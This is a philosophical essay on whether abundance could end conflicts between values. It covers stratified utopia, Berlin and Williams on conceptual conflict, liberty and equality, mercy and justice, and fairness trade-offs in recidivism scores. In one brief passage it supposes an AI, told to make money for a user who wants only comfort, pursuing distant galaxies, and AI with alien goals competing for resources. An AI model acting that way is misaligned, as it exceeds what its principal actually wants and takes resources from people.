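A small bargaining model in the essay shows that different preferences about place can be enough to give both sides nearly everything they want. Suppose the mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1 point, while the exotic side values them the other way round. If they split everything equally, each side scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100 out of a possible 101. Two standard solutions from bargaining theory both give the second division. In this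 model, neither side values additional resources less as it gets more of them, so the whole gain comes from their different preferences.

The author also thinks such a division would be good, and defends it with a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", the idea that in the best future nobody should mourn the loss of something. Turning the Earth into a machine for producing bliss would break this principle, even if it slightly raised total wellbeing. So would giving mundane values the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards, since people's descendants and holy places would eventually have to make way. The author finds it somewhat troubling for one side to take 99 percent of the stars, but doubts that the number of stars is a good measure of what each side receives.

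The author puts the likelihood of such a future at about 5 percent, which depends on four premises. The first is that resources will go to the values that care most about them, and the author gives this 75 percent. A market or a negotiation could bring it about, and so could a single ruler who cared about both kinds of value. The author thinks that even a war might, if each side fought hardest for what it wanted most. (A reader of the essay replied that wars would more probably end with one winner taking everything.)

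The second premise, at 50 percent, is that mundane and exotic values will have comparable influence when resources are divided. An AI with goals alien to people's could prevent this by competing for the galaxies itself. The third, at 45 percent, is that people with the two kinds of value will still want different resources by then. They might not if, for example, someone who only wants a comfortable life tells an AI to make as much money as possible and the AI goes after distant galaxies for her.

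The author gives the lowest figure, 30 percent, to the fourth premise, that the division will last. People in the far future may not honour their ancestors' agreements, and a group whose values change might try to take back what it had given away. Tomasik similarly thinks it would be very hard to make AI systems that keep their original goals while learning and changing for billions of years.

The four figures multiply to just over 5 percent. The first three give about 17 percent, so even a reader certain that the division would last should not, on these figures, expect it to happen. The author calls the multiplication naive and says the figures could easily change with more thought. A low probability doesn't refute the claim that every good could have a place, since unlikely things are still possible. But it weakens the claim as a reply to pluralists who fear that one set of values will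 push out the rest, because it suggests that wealth is unlikely to prevent this without a lot of luck or planning.

The essay also departs from Nozick on what people should know. Its author wants "firewalls" to keep information about the outer layers from reaching the inner ones, since ordinary concerns might seem trivial beside galaxy-sized projects. People in the inner layers could move outward after death if they would have approved of this on reflection. Nozick's framework, however, works only if people can compare communities while they live in them and leave the ones they like less. A person who has never heard of the outer layers has not chosen to stay where she is, so her staying is weak evidence that the arrangement suits her.

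### What the case assumes

The case for separate places is strong where values can be satisfied with limited resources or where people want different things. It is much weaker when two linear values, which are realized in proportion to the resources they get, compete for the same resources, because no division gives both nearly everything. It also assumes that people care mainly about what happens in their own place. Slavery on a distant planet violates the demand that nobody anywhere be a slave, however free one's own planet is. The case further assumes that nobody uses their share to threaten others, for instance by promising to create whatever a rival finds most horrible.

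Even people with modest demands can want the same place. *Stratified Utopia* concedes this in a reply to a reader, with the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish temple were never rebuilt there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. The usual remedies fail, because neither group would accept a perfect copy on another planet. The paper's view is that most human values are easier to reconcile than these, but it presents this as a claim about the values people happen to have, which could turn out to be false.

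The case also works better for conflicts between people than for conflicts inside one person. Suppose a woman loves both the silence of the monastery and the noise of the carnival, and wants a life shaped fully by each. Giving each way of life its own planet would satisfy people who want only one, but she would have to choose, or spend some years on each planet and have less of both. *Stratified Utopia* suggests copying a person so that one copy stays in an inner layer while the other moves outward. Both lives would then exist, but neither copy would have the life with both goods that she wanted.

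## The case that some conflicts are conceptual

Berlin thought that values can clash inside one person, as they do for the woman who loves both the monastery and the carnival, and that neither value has to be a mistake. For almost forty years he argued that some clashes come from the goods themselves, most fully in the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* and in a 1988 address published in The New York Review of Books and also known as *The Pursuit of the Ideal*.

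### From experience to necessity

In the last part of the 1958 lecture, Berlin attacked the old belief that everything people rightly value must fit together in the end. He thought that philosophers from Plato to the followers of Hegel and Marx held this belief because a universe without harmony seemed irrational to them. But he argued that they had no proof, and that without proof people must go by ordinary observation. People observe that justice sometimes clashes with generosity, and private loyalties with public ones. They find that they must choose between ends that matter equally, and that pursuing one means sacrificing another.

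A defender of abundance can accept all of this, since Berlin's observations come from societies short of money and labour. But Berlin went further and called it "a necessary, not a contingent, truth" that people cannot have everything. A shortage of hospitals is contingent, because a country could have built more. A necessary truth, such as seven being an odd number, could not have been otherwise, however many resources people had.

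He repeated the claim near the end of his life. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), a short credo he wrote for a 1994 ceremony at the University of Toronto, he said that people cannot have everything they want even in theory. In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996), he named eight ultimate values, among them truth, liberty, mercy and beauty. If such values are incompatible, he wrote, a perfect world that combines them all "cannot be conceived, let alone exist". If shortage were the only obstacle, people could conceive of that world even if they could never build it, just as they can imagine a world with more nurses or more land.

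In his 1988 address, Berlin defended this claim by arguing that anyone who says justice and mercy clash in our world but would be in harmony in a perfect one no longer means by those words what we mean. If a judge in the perfect world gave every criminal the whole punishment he deserved and also let him off, we would not know what "deserved" meant there.

Berlin's argument about meaning does not work for every conflict. A poor mother who cannot feed both her own children and her neighbour's has to choose between them. If she becomes rich, she can feed them all without any change in what "loyalty" and "kindness" mean. The argument succeeds only where the conflict is part of what the words mean, and Berlin gave no test for telling which conflicts those are.

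Berlin's opponents also argued from logic. True answers cannot contradict one another, so if justice truly requires the sentence, mercy seemingly cannot require the pardon. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who shared Berlin's pluralism, thought this confuses values with beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rational people must regard conflicts between beliefs as removable but need not regard ethical conflicts that way. If two maps put a village on opposite sides of a river, at least one map is wrong. But if a man promises to visit his sick mother and to attend a friend's wedding, then finds that both fall on the same day, neither promise turns out to be false.

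*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, considers how a language model could use links between truths to fill gaps in its training data and correct errors. For example, a model that has learned that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York. Queloz argues that truths about values may not fit together in this way, because the values themselves conflict, and not merely because time is short. If he is right, a more capable AI might reason without mistakes and still find no answer that reconciles those values.

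### The loss that a right choice leaves

Williams restated Berlin's point in *Conflicts of Values* (1981), writing that we cannot conceive of all conflict between values ending without some loss of value. People can end a conflict by giving up one of the goods. If a country forgot about mercy, its judges would never have to weigh it against justice, but the country would have lost something valuable. So the end of a conflict is weak evidence that people now have both goods. If a rich society stopped arguing about privacy and security, its members might have plenty of both, or they might have stopped caring about privacy.

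Berlin argued in 1958 that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they cannot have everything and must decide what to sacrifice. He thought this freedom would lose much of its importance in a world without conflicts between goods. This seems only partly right. Someone with enough time and money for every career she wanted would not have to give any of them up, but she might still object strongly if another person chose the order for her.

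Williams also thought that a loss can remain after somebody chooses correctly. One of his examples was Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Someone in Agamemnon's position might act for the best and still have good reason for regret, because the claim he overrode was real. Berlin took a similar view of compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* gives the example of a society that sacrifices some liberty for equality or security. Berlin thought that the lost liberty is still valuable, so people should regret the loss even if they were right to accept it.

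But regret after a right choice does not show that a conflict is conceptual. Agamemnon faced his choice because his ships needed wind, and engines would have removed that need. The hospital managers with too few nurses may also have regretted a correct decision that a bigger budget would have made unnecessary. Regret is evidence that both goods matter, but it takes a separate argument to show that wealth could not have provided both.

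### Three meanings of "conceptual"

Berlin called it "a conceptual truth" that some great goods cannot live together. He could have meant at least three things, and technology would affect each differently.

Two goods may contradict each other by definition, so that having one means lacking the other. A dinner that the hosts have planned for weeks cannot also be spontaneous in any possible world, just as a bachelor cannot be married.

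Two goods may exclude each other in the same case even though both are possible, and even common, elsewhere. Berlin's early philosophical work contains a parallel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Berlin, he held that nothing can look yellow all over and blue all over to the same observer at the same time. A yellow wall can still stand next to a blue one. He thought this truth about colours was neither an ordinary fact, which we could imagine to be false, nor a simple consequence of what "yellow" and "blue" mean. Berlin may not have had such truths in mind in 1988, but they would explain how he could call a truth conceptual without proving it from definitions.

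People may also be unable to combine two goods because of their temperament. Someone who checks every figure twice may find it hard to dance without counting the steps. Nothing about accuracy or dancing rules out the combination, and some people manage both.

Berlin did not separate these meanings. In 1988 he said that collisions of values are "of the essence of what they are and what we are", which refers to both the nature of the goods and the nature of people. The pairs of goods he gave as examples conflict in different ways.

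Justice and mercy exclude each other in the same case, as they did for the judge who had to punish or pardon one prisoner. They are compatible as general ideals, because she can punish that prisoner and pardon the next. Even with perfect compassion and a perfect sense of what people deserve, she would still have to choose between punishing and pardoning each prisoner.

Spontaneity and planning conflict mostly as temperaments. A single act cannot be both planned and spontaneous, but this hardly matters, because someone can plan her work and improvise her weekends. It is hard, though, to be both a wholeheartedly spontaneous person and a wholehearted planner. Berlin seems to have meant traits of character in his 1988 address, since he contrasted spontaneity, which he called a human quality, with a capacity for careful calculation.

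Berlin valued planning largely because the welfare of society may depend on it. If AI worked out the train timetables and kept hospitals stocked, people could be much more spontaneous without anyone going short. Cheap skilled work would remove a good part of the conflict between planning and spontaneity, but it would not help someone who admires foresight as a virtue and wants to have it herself.

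Knowledge and happiness conflict because of how people react to what they learn. Their definitions do not contradict each other, since learning often makes people happy. Berlin used the example of cancer in a 1983 interview, adding that "Ignorance can be bliss," and in 1994 he gave the example of someone who knows that he has an incurable disease. These are weak examples of a conflict that would remain despite abundance, because better medicine might cure the disease, and the patient would then be glad to have known. A mother who learns that her son died in pain is a stronger example, since no amount of wealth can change the past.

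Joseph Raz, who imagined the choice between the legal and the musical career, applied the idea to whole lives in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought different ways of life display different virtues, and he called two ways of life incompatible if, on reasonable assumptions about human nature, one person cannot normally combine them. A man can be both an ideal teacher and an ideal father, but Raz thought one person cannot normally lead both a life of action and a life of contemplation, or have all the virtues of a nun and all those of a mother.

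Raz saw value as well as misfortune in the existence of such choices. Reviewing Raz's later book *Ethics in the Public Domain* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel explains Raz's view that a way of life is worth much more if the person living it accepted it freely and had other options. A nun who could have been a mother has given something up, but having had that option adds to the value of the life she chose.

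Because Raz's definition refers to human nature, some of the lives he calls incompatible might become compatible if people changed. Living much longer would help too, since someone who lived for three hundred years could spend a century in politics and another in contemplation. But nobody could devote her whole life to both, however long she lived. If whole-life devotion is part of what makes each way of life good, the two are incompatible by definition.

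### If technology can change people

Wealth by itself would do little about conflicts of temperament, since rich people can be as anxious as poor people. But the science that made people rich might also let them change their temperaments. For example, a drug might allow the mother to know how her son died without suffering from the knowledge.

Whether she would then have both knowledge and happiness depends on what happiness is. If it is a pleasant state of mind, she would have both. If it means having good reason to be glad about one's life, the drug would not give it to her. If grief for a son is part of loving him, as most people think, the drug would also take away some of her love, and so replace the conflict between knowledge and happiness with one between happiness and love. A milder drug might spare her years of despair and leave the grief. That would probably be an improvement, though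 she would still be less happy than if she had never known.

Berlin had a similar worry about curing unhappy artists. In the 1983 interview, he said that some art "springs from wounds", and gave Dostoevsky and Kafka as examples. He said he did not know what literature we would have if a competent psychoanalyst had treated such people. He was only guessing, and a calm Dostoevsky might have written equally great books of another kind. Whether the novels needed the suffering is a question about how minds work, so a better understanding of minds could answer it.

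The strength of Berlin's argument about temperament therefore depends on how fixed he thought human nature was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin, he rejected a fixed and fully specified human nature but believed that human nature has limits. Human faces, for example, vary enormously but are still recognizably human. Berlin also thought that at least some of the basic concepts people use to understand the world change with their experience. A conceptual truth that depends on such concepts could hold for everyone who has lived so far but fail for their altered descendants.

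Berlin answered in 1988 that a world without these conflicts is "altogether beyond our ken", and that we have to live by the values we know on earth. This is a good answer to philosophers who promise harmony in heaven or at the end of history. It works less well against people who expect to redesign minds, because they see such a world as a practical option. But Berlin could still ask whether the redesigned people would have lost some of our goods, and Williams's point about loss gives a reason to take that question seriously.

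### Has Berlin proved it?

Critics can fairly complain that Berlin asserted the impossibility of a perfect world more than he proved it. He argued from experience that some goods are necessarily incompatible, but experience alone cannot show necessity. For most of history, people could have confirmed without exception that nobody could hear an orchestra while alone in bed, but this was true only because nobody had invented recording.

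His later writings do not supply the missing argument. The 1996 sentence about the inconceivable world begins with "if", so it states what follows if the values are incompatible but does not show that they are. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a web page about the lecture's drafts, describes his later style as a repetitive "rhetorical scatter-gun" that lacks explicit logical steps. *Ethical pluralism*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the critic Brown concluded that Berlin had failed to show that conflicts of value are insoluble in principle.

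The Mises Review, discussing John Gray's account of Berlin, questions whether anyone ever claimed that a perfect life includes every form of value. Even if Aristotle thought that an unjust man cannot really be brave, it does not follow that one person can live both the active and the contemplative life perfectly at the same time. This may be a fair correction to Berlin's history of philosophy, but it does not help defenders of abundance who claim that nobody would need to sacrifice one good for another, because their view is close to the one Berlin attacked.

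The best reply on Berlin's behalf is to test each pair of goods separately. As in the test for resource conflicts, we suppose that everybody has all the resources they ask for, and we add whatever temperament would help. We then try to describe a case in which both goods are fully present, in the ordinary sense of both words. If we can do this for every situation in which the goods seemed to clash, wealth or changes in people could in principle end the conflict. If every attempt fails for some situation, and we can see why it must, the conflict comes from the goods themselves.

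Loyalty and honesty, which Queloz lists as conflicting values, are an example. Suppose a woman tells a friend in confidence that she is seriously ill, and the woman's sister then asks the friend whether anything is wrong. The friend cannot both keep the secret and give the sister a full and honest answer, and neither more money nor a different character would change that. The friend could refuse to answer, which would avoid a lie but still keep the truth from the sister.

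Berlin needs only one sound example to show that some goods cannot always coexist, and so to refute the claim that abundance would end every conflict. But one example does not show how many such conflicts there are or how much they matter. An awkward secret between friends, for example, gives little reason to fear an AI that sets values for everyone. Pluralists need examples in which the loss is serious, and critics can dispute each of these by offering better definitions, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did when he denied that liberty and equality, properly understood, conflict at all.

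### What pluralists can concede

Pluralists can accept that many everyday conflicts come from limited resources. Berlin said in 1994 that some central values are in harmony and some are not. In 1988 he warned against dramatising the incompatibility of values, since people in different societies agree about a great deal. He also thought the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering.

Several of Isaiah Berlin's own examples involve shortage. In 1988 he said that societies may have to limit liberty to feed the hungry and shelter the homeless. In a poor country this might take heavy taxes or strict controls on trade, but in a very rich one a small tax would be enough.

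Another of his examples is an artist who leaves his family in misery and squalor while he creates a masterpiece. An income for every household would end the squalor but not necessarily the misery, because his children might want his company as much as his money, and he would still have to decide how many hours to spend with them.

Berlin also asked whether a man should resist a monstrous tyranny if it costs his parents or children their lives. Wealth would not end this conflict, since a tyrant can threaten a rich man's family too. But a man could have both courage and family loyalty if there were no tyrant, so the conflict does not come from the nature of those goods. Pluralists therefore cannot show that a conflict is conceptual just by showing that money would not end it.

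## Liberty against equality and mercy against justice, examined closely

Pluralists' two best-known examples of conflicting goods are liberty and equality, and mercy and justice. If abundance ended both conflicts, the claim that an AI setting values for everyone must sacrifice great goods would be much weaker. Some philosophers deny that either conflict is real, regardless of how rich people are.

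### A basketball player's earnings

The most famous argument that liberty upsets equality comes from an earlier chapter of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks readers to imagine a society with whatever division of wealth they consider just, such as equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a star basketball player, then signs a contract giving him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people watch him play over the season, so he earns $250,000 and becomes far richer than anyone else. His fans had a right to the money they started with, and they chose to spend it on him. Nozick asks what could be unjust about the result.

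A government that wants to keep shares equal must either forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick aimed the example at every principle that requires wealth to follow a pattern, including reward by merit or need. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023), an introduction to the argument, concludes that such principles are "necessarily incompatible" with individual freedom. If that is right, greater wealth cannot end the conflict, because shortage does not cause it.

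In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, the opening chapter of his 1995 book, G. A. Cohen replied that the fans may have agreed to less than Nozick supposes. Each fan thought seeing a game was worth 25 cents, but it doesn't follow that they wanted Chamberlain to have $250,000 or thought about what he could do with it. Great wealth can give him power over other people, including those who never went to a game and children not yet born. A fan who believed in equality and foresaw this might have good reason to stay home.

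Cohen also thought Nozick counted only some of the losses of liberty. A rule against large fortunes limits what Chamberlain may do, but his property also limits other people's freedom, since the police will remove anyone who camps on his land. A cap on fortunes may therefore take some liberty from the rich and give some to everyone else. Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024), a sympathetic account of Cohen's views in a socialist magazine, treats it as absurd to think that people must accept an unequal society to preserve liberty.

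This is a strong reply to the claim that equality always reduces liberty overall, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that equality deprives some people of a liberty they value. Some fans may consider all the consequences and still want to pay Chamberlain, and a government that insists on equality will have to stop them or tax him. Cohen hoped that few people in an egalitarian society would want to make such payments. If nobody did, everyone could be free to make them and shares would stay equal. So liberty and equality can coexist, but no government can both guarantee equality and promise never to interfere with payments. Whether they conflict in practice depends on what people want to do with their money, and having more of it doesn't obviously change that.

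### What a thousandfold rise in income changes

Many supporters of equality care mainly that nobody should be poor. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that having the same amount is unimportant in itself. He imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If each person got four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. Scarcity causes this conflict between equality and survival, because with fifty units equal shares would save everyone.

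Frankfurt set "enough" well above bare survival. He thought a person has enough money when she is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than she has.

Suppose that average income rises to 1,000 times today's. With a constant population, this would take about 42 years at the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario. If the government then paid everybody today's average income, it would cost 0.1 percent of output. The same guarantee today would take all output and leave everyone with the same income. At a tax rate of 0.1 percent, Chamberlain would owe $250 of his $250,000, which few people who value liberty would call a serious loss.

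A strict libertarian might still object. Nozick held that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, and a low rate doesn't change what kind of act it is. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that libertarians recognise many values but think the state should concern itself only with liberty and leave the others to civil society. At 0.1 percent, civil society could probably pay for the floor. If one person in a hundred gave away a tenth of an average income, their gifts would cover the whole cost. Abundance could therefore almost end the conflict over a decent minimum, even for people who reject taxation on principle, provided that a few people are generous.

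But this result depends on keeping the floor at today's average. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty when their income is below 60 percent of their country's median. If every income rose a thousandfold, the same number of people would fall below that line.

Abundance does just as little to resolve the conflict for people who measure equality by ratios of wealth. If everyone in Nozick's example starts with $10,000, Chamberlain ends the season with $260,000, 26 times as much as a typical fan. To hold him to ten times as much, the government would have to take about $160,000, or 64 percent of his earnings. If every figure were 1,000 times larger, fans would have $10 million each and Chamberlain would have $260 million, but the government would still have to take 64 percent of his earnings.

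A rich man may mind a tax less if it leaves him $100 million, since he can still buy nearly anything. A supporter of equality may likewise mind inequality less if the poorest person in the country is a millionaire. Wealth shrinks the dispute for people who care about inequality only because of hardship. It doesn't resolve the dispute for those who think large gaps are unjust in themselves, or for those who think people have a right to pay whom they like.

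Cohen's concern about power falls between these cases. A secure income lets people refuse a bad job, so employers lose the power that comes from other people's need. But when rich people compete to influence an election or buy a newspaper, success depends on how much more money they have than their rivals. A limit on campaign spending would restrict liberty less than a limit on fortunes, and it would be just as necessary in a rich country, because richer donors could spend more. If machines did nearly all the work, there would also be a new danger, because someone who owned most of them could pay for everybody's income floor out of 0.1 percent of output, and everybody's comfort would depend on that owner's choice to keep paying.

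### Dworkin's denial

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Ronald Dworkin argued that pluralists create the conflict by defining the goods badly. According to Melnyk's *An Interpretation of Value Change* (2021), Dworkin thought Berlin took liberty to mean being free to do whatever one wants, and equality to mean everyone having the same, whether they work or kidnap people. Few supporters of equality want kidnappers to do as well as people who work, and few people think a law against murder sacrifices a liberty worth regretting.

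Dworkin proposed that people should understand each value in the light of the others. Melnyk describes Dworkin's method in four steps taken from an earlier commentator. We start from the premise that values do not conflict. When two of them seem to, we look for a new interpretation of one or both that would remove the conflict. We then check whether that interpretation fits what we already believed about the value, and if it does, we adopt it.

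Dworkin's own theory of equality shows how this might work for Chamberlain. He thought that people who work harder or take more risks may fairly end up richer, but that nobody deserves to be poor for lack of talent. So he proposed taxes modelled on the insurance people would have bought against having few marketable talents, if they had not known which talents they would have. He also understood liberty as the freedom to do as one likes while respecting other people's rights. On this view, Chamberlain loses no liberty when he pays the tax, because other people had a right to that part of the money.

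If Dworkin is right, liberty and equality do not conflict in a poor society either, so abundance makes no difference to whether they conflict. But his method cannot show that he is right, since its first step assumes that values do not conflict. His interpretation therefore has to be tested against the beliefs people already hold, and a libertarian who tested it this way would reject it, because she has always believed that the money was Chamberlain's once his fans had freely given it to him.

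Melnyk, who prefers Dworkin's approach to Berlin's, illustrates the conflict between liberty and equality with a birthday cake. The host has cut one slice for each guest, and someone takes two. A second cake would end this conflict without anyone having to rethink either value, whatever the example shows about interpretation.

Melnyk also raises a difficulty for Dworkin that matters more in a world of abundance. He held that people share concepts such as equality because they share the practices in which those concepts appear, but she points out that new technologies may create situations for which no shared practice exists yet. Dworkin's theory of equality relies heavily on the difference between income from people's choices and income from luck. If machines did nearly all the work, most income would come from owning machines and land. People would have to work out again what equality requires,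 and they might not agree.

### A judge who lacks nothing

In his *Proslogion*, the eleventh-century monk Anselm of Canterbury asked how God can spare wicked people who deserve eternal death if God does only what is just. *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (Markosian 2013) explains that justice seems to require giving people what they deserve, while mercy means treating them less harshly than that. Since God lacks nothing, the puzzle cannot come from scarce resources.

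In *Mercy and Legal Justice*, reprinted in his 1988 book with Jean Hampton, the American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy turned the puzzle into a dilemma for human judges. Suppose a judge gives a thief a lighter sentence because the thief was desperate. If desperation makes the theft less serious, the lighter sentence is what the thief deserves, and the judge has been just. If it doesn't, the thief gets less than he deserves, and the judge has been unjust. Either way, mercy does not seem to be a separate virtue.

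One reply is that mercy is equity, the correction of a general rule that produces an unjust result in a particular case. For centuries the English law of murder did not distinguish intentional from accidental killing, and kings used the royal power of mercy to make the distinction. In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum connected mercy with this close attention to particular cases. Tasioulas reports in *Mercy* (2003) why Nussbaum thinks this attention usually leads to lighter sentences. Life puts so many obstacles in the way of obeying the law that a careful look at any case tends to turn up more reasons for leniency than for severity.

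Abundance would help judges to be equitable, fitting their judgments to each case. Investigating every defendant's life takes a great deal of skilled work, and if AI made that work cheap, courts could find many of the facts they now miss. But the philosopher Peter Geach denied that relaxing a law in a deserving case is mercy. On his view, sparing the accidental killer is justice. Appealing to equity therefore ends the conflict between mercy and justice by leaving nothing that a defender of mercy like Geach would recognise as mercy.

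Another reply compares the judge to a creditor. A creditor may cancel the debt of someone who has fallen on hard times without injustice, because she has a right to the money but no duty to collect it. Thomas Aquinas used a similar idea to solve Anselm's puzzle, holding that sins are ultimately against God, who may therefore forgive them. But an offender owes nothing to the judge in a criminal case, and the judge has a duty to impose the sentence. In a later essay, *Punishment, Forgiveness, and Mercy*, Murphy points out that American criminal cases have names like State v. Smith because a crime is an injury to the whole community. The state can prosecute even if the victim forgives the offender, and some states compel victims to testify.

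Tasioulas accepts that mercy departs from justice and denies that this makes it a vice. On his account, a judge should first work out what the offender deserves for the crime, including any circumstances that made it less serious. She should then ask whether that sentence would be too harsh for this person, given his life and character. He describes four common reasons for answering yes:

- The offender had a terrible upbringing, with severe poverty or abuse.
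- He has a decent character but committed the crime under unusual pressure.
- He is already suffering some grave misfortune, like a father who broke the law by not fitting smoke detectors and then lost his whole family in a fire.
- He has sincerely repented and changed his life.

An English case from 1949 gives an example of such pressure. A woman whose husband had been violent towards her killed him after he had gone to bed. The courts rejected her defence of provocation, so she was guilty of murder. But the jury recommended mercy, the state commuted her death sentence to life imprisonment, and she went free in less than three years.

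Philippa Foot made the most serious objection to this account. She thought that calling an act unjust implies that, all things considered, one should not do it, so no judge could be right to choose an unjust sentence. Tasioulas answers that Foot said the same about "cruel". If the full sentence would be cruel to the bereaved father and a lighter one would be unjust, then on Foot's view the judge should not impose either, which cannot be right. Each word is better understood as naming one real reason against a sentence. Another proposal is that justice allows a range of sentences and mercy means choosing the lightest. Tasioulas objects that mercy sometimes calls for no punishment at all, so the range would have to include no punishment in nearly every case, and justice would then require very little.

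### Fewer crimes, the same choice

The conflict between justice and mercy is different from the cases in which a judge has to choose between them.

Abundance would probably remove many occasions for conflict between mercy and justice. People with secure incomes have less reason to steal, and someone with money and a home can more easily leave a violent husband before the violence ends in a killing. Some of Tasioulas's reasons for mercy would also apply less often, because childhood poverty would disappear, better medicine would cure some of the offenders whose illness now calls for leniency, and automatic sprinklers would prevent some fatal fires. But rich parents can be cruel, rich people commit crimes of jealousy and ambition, and whether an offender repents does not depend on wealth.

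A rich state could also compensate victims generously, by rebuilding a burned house within days or paying for the best treatment of an injury, though it could not compensate a victim who had died. Compensation would settle the victim's claim for damages, but not the community's claim that the offender deserves punishment.

Wealth would also remove some reasons for leniency that are not mercy. Governments sometimes shorten sentences to relieve crowded prisons or save the expense of a trial, and Tasioulas does not count this as mercy, because the reason is not concern for the offender. He also quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that lighter sentences lead to more crime and so to more victims. To the extent that Posner is right, the conflict he describes is about resources, since a society with excellent protection against crime could be lenient without endangering anybody.

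Suppose that all this reduced the number of hard cases from 1,000 a year to ten. That would be an enormous improvement, and it would matter far more to most people than the philosophical question. But in each of the ten cases the judge would face the same choice as before, and so would an AI deciding in the judge's place.

### Two standards of equal treatment

Disputes about mercy and equality depend so much on definitions that it helps to look at a conflict researchers have proved mathematically. It arises in programs that predict who will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, which American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups,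 since about the same share of those who received it in each group went on to reoffend.

Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why by relating four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who do not get the label, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who do. For any group,

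false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a program labels people as high-risk for reoffending, with a precision of 80 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program labels 400 of them high-risk, and at 80 percent precision it must also label 100 people who do not reoffend, or 20 percent of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, only 200 people reoffend. The program labels 160 of them high-risk and wrongly labels 40 of the 800 non-reoffenders, a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A non-reoffender in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as one in the second, although the program has the same precision and miss rate for both groups.

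Chouldechova points out that the makers of a program can equalise any two of the three measures by giving up the third. Here is what that would mean for these groups:

| Measures kept equal | Base rate | Precision | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| | 20% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 50% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
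| | 20% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

If a program that predicts reoffending has the same precision (the share of its high-risk labels that are right) and the same false-positive rate for two groups, it can miss 80 percent of the reoffenders in one of them. If it has the same false-positive and false-negative rates for both groups instead, a high-risk label can be right 80 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent for the other. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. To match the groups' precision and false-positive rates, the program would have had to miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders.

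Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability of reoffending. Their first condition is that the probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend should too. A program can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if it predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Similarly, it can nearly meet them only if the rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. These results also apply to human judges.

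### Could abundance make base rates equal or prediction perfect?

Abundance might bring base rates closer together. If one group reoffends more because it is poorer, ending poverty should reduce the gap. Part of the recorded gap may also be an error, since, as Chouldechova warns, the data cover only the offences for which the police catch someone. But a court can also group people by age or sex, for example, and some differences between those groups would probably outlast poverty.

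A general fall in crime would reduce the harm even if the groups remained unequal. Suppose that the base rates fell tenfold, from 50 and 20 percent to 5 and 2 percent, and that the program kept its precision and miss rate. The false-positive rates would then be about 1.05 and 0.41 percent. The law-abiding members of one group would still be about two and a half times as likely as those of the other to get a wrong label, but the gap would be well under one percentage point, and only 14 people would get a wrong label instead of 140. (Keeping the same precision would be harder, because reoffenders would be rarer.)

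Money can also influence behaviour directly. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider programs whose decisions lead to fines, sentences or benefits. People respond to these consequences, so an authority can equalise the base rates by setting different consequences for each group. The program can then treat both groups equally by the usual measures, but two people who receive the same decision may face different fines. Penn and Patty show that an authority can avoid this inequality in many circumstances, but not all. Where it cannot, a richer authority could replace the fines with rewards, but one group would still get larger rewards.

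Perfect prediction is realistic only when the fact being predicted already exists. A rich hospital could replace a cheap screening test for a disease with the best available examination for every patient, and the errors might almost disappear. But whether a man will rob someone next year depends partly on whom he meets and what he decides, which even a more powerful computer cannot look up. Better AI would probably make such predictions much more accurate, but not perfect.

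Abundance can also remove the need to predict. A bank that could afford to lend to everyone would not need credit scores, and a city with a good school place for every child would not need to rank the children. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to offer people help instead of punishing them, and a rich society could offer that help to everyone. Detention is different, because nobody wants everyone locked up. As long as a court must decide which defendants to hold before trial, it has to choose between standards of equal treatment that it cannot fully meet together.

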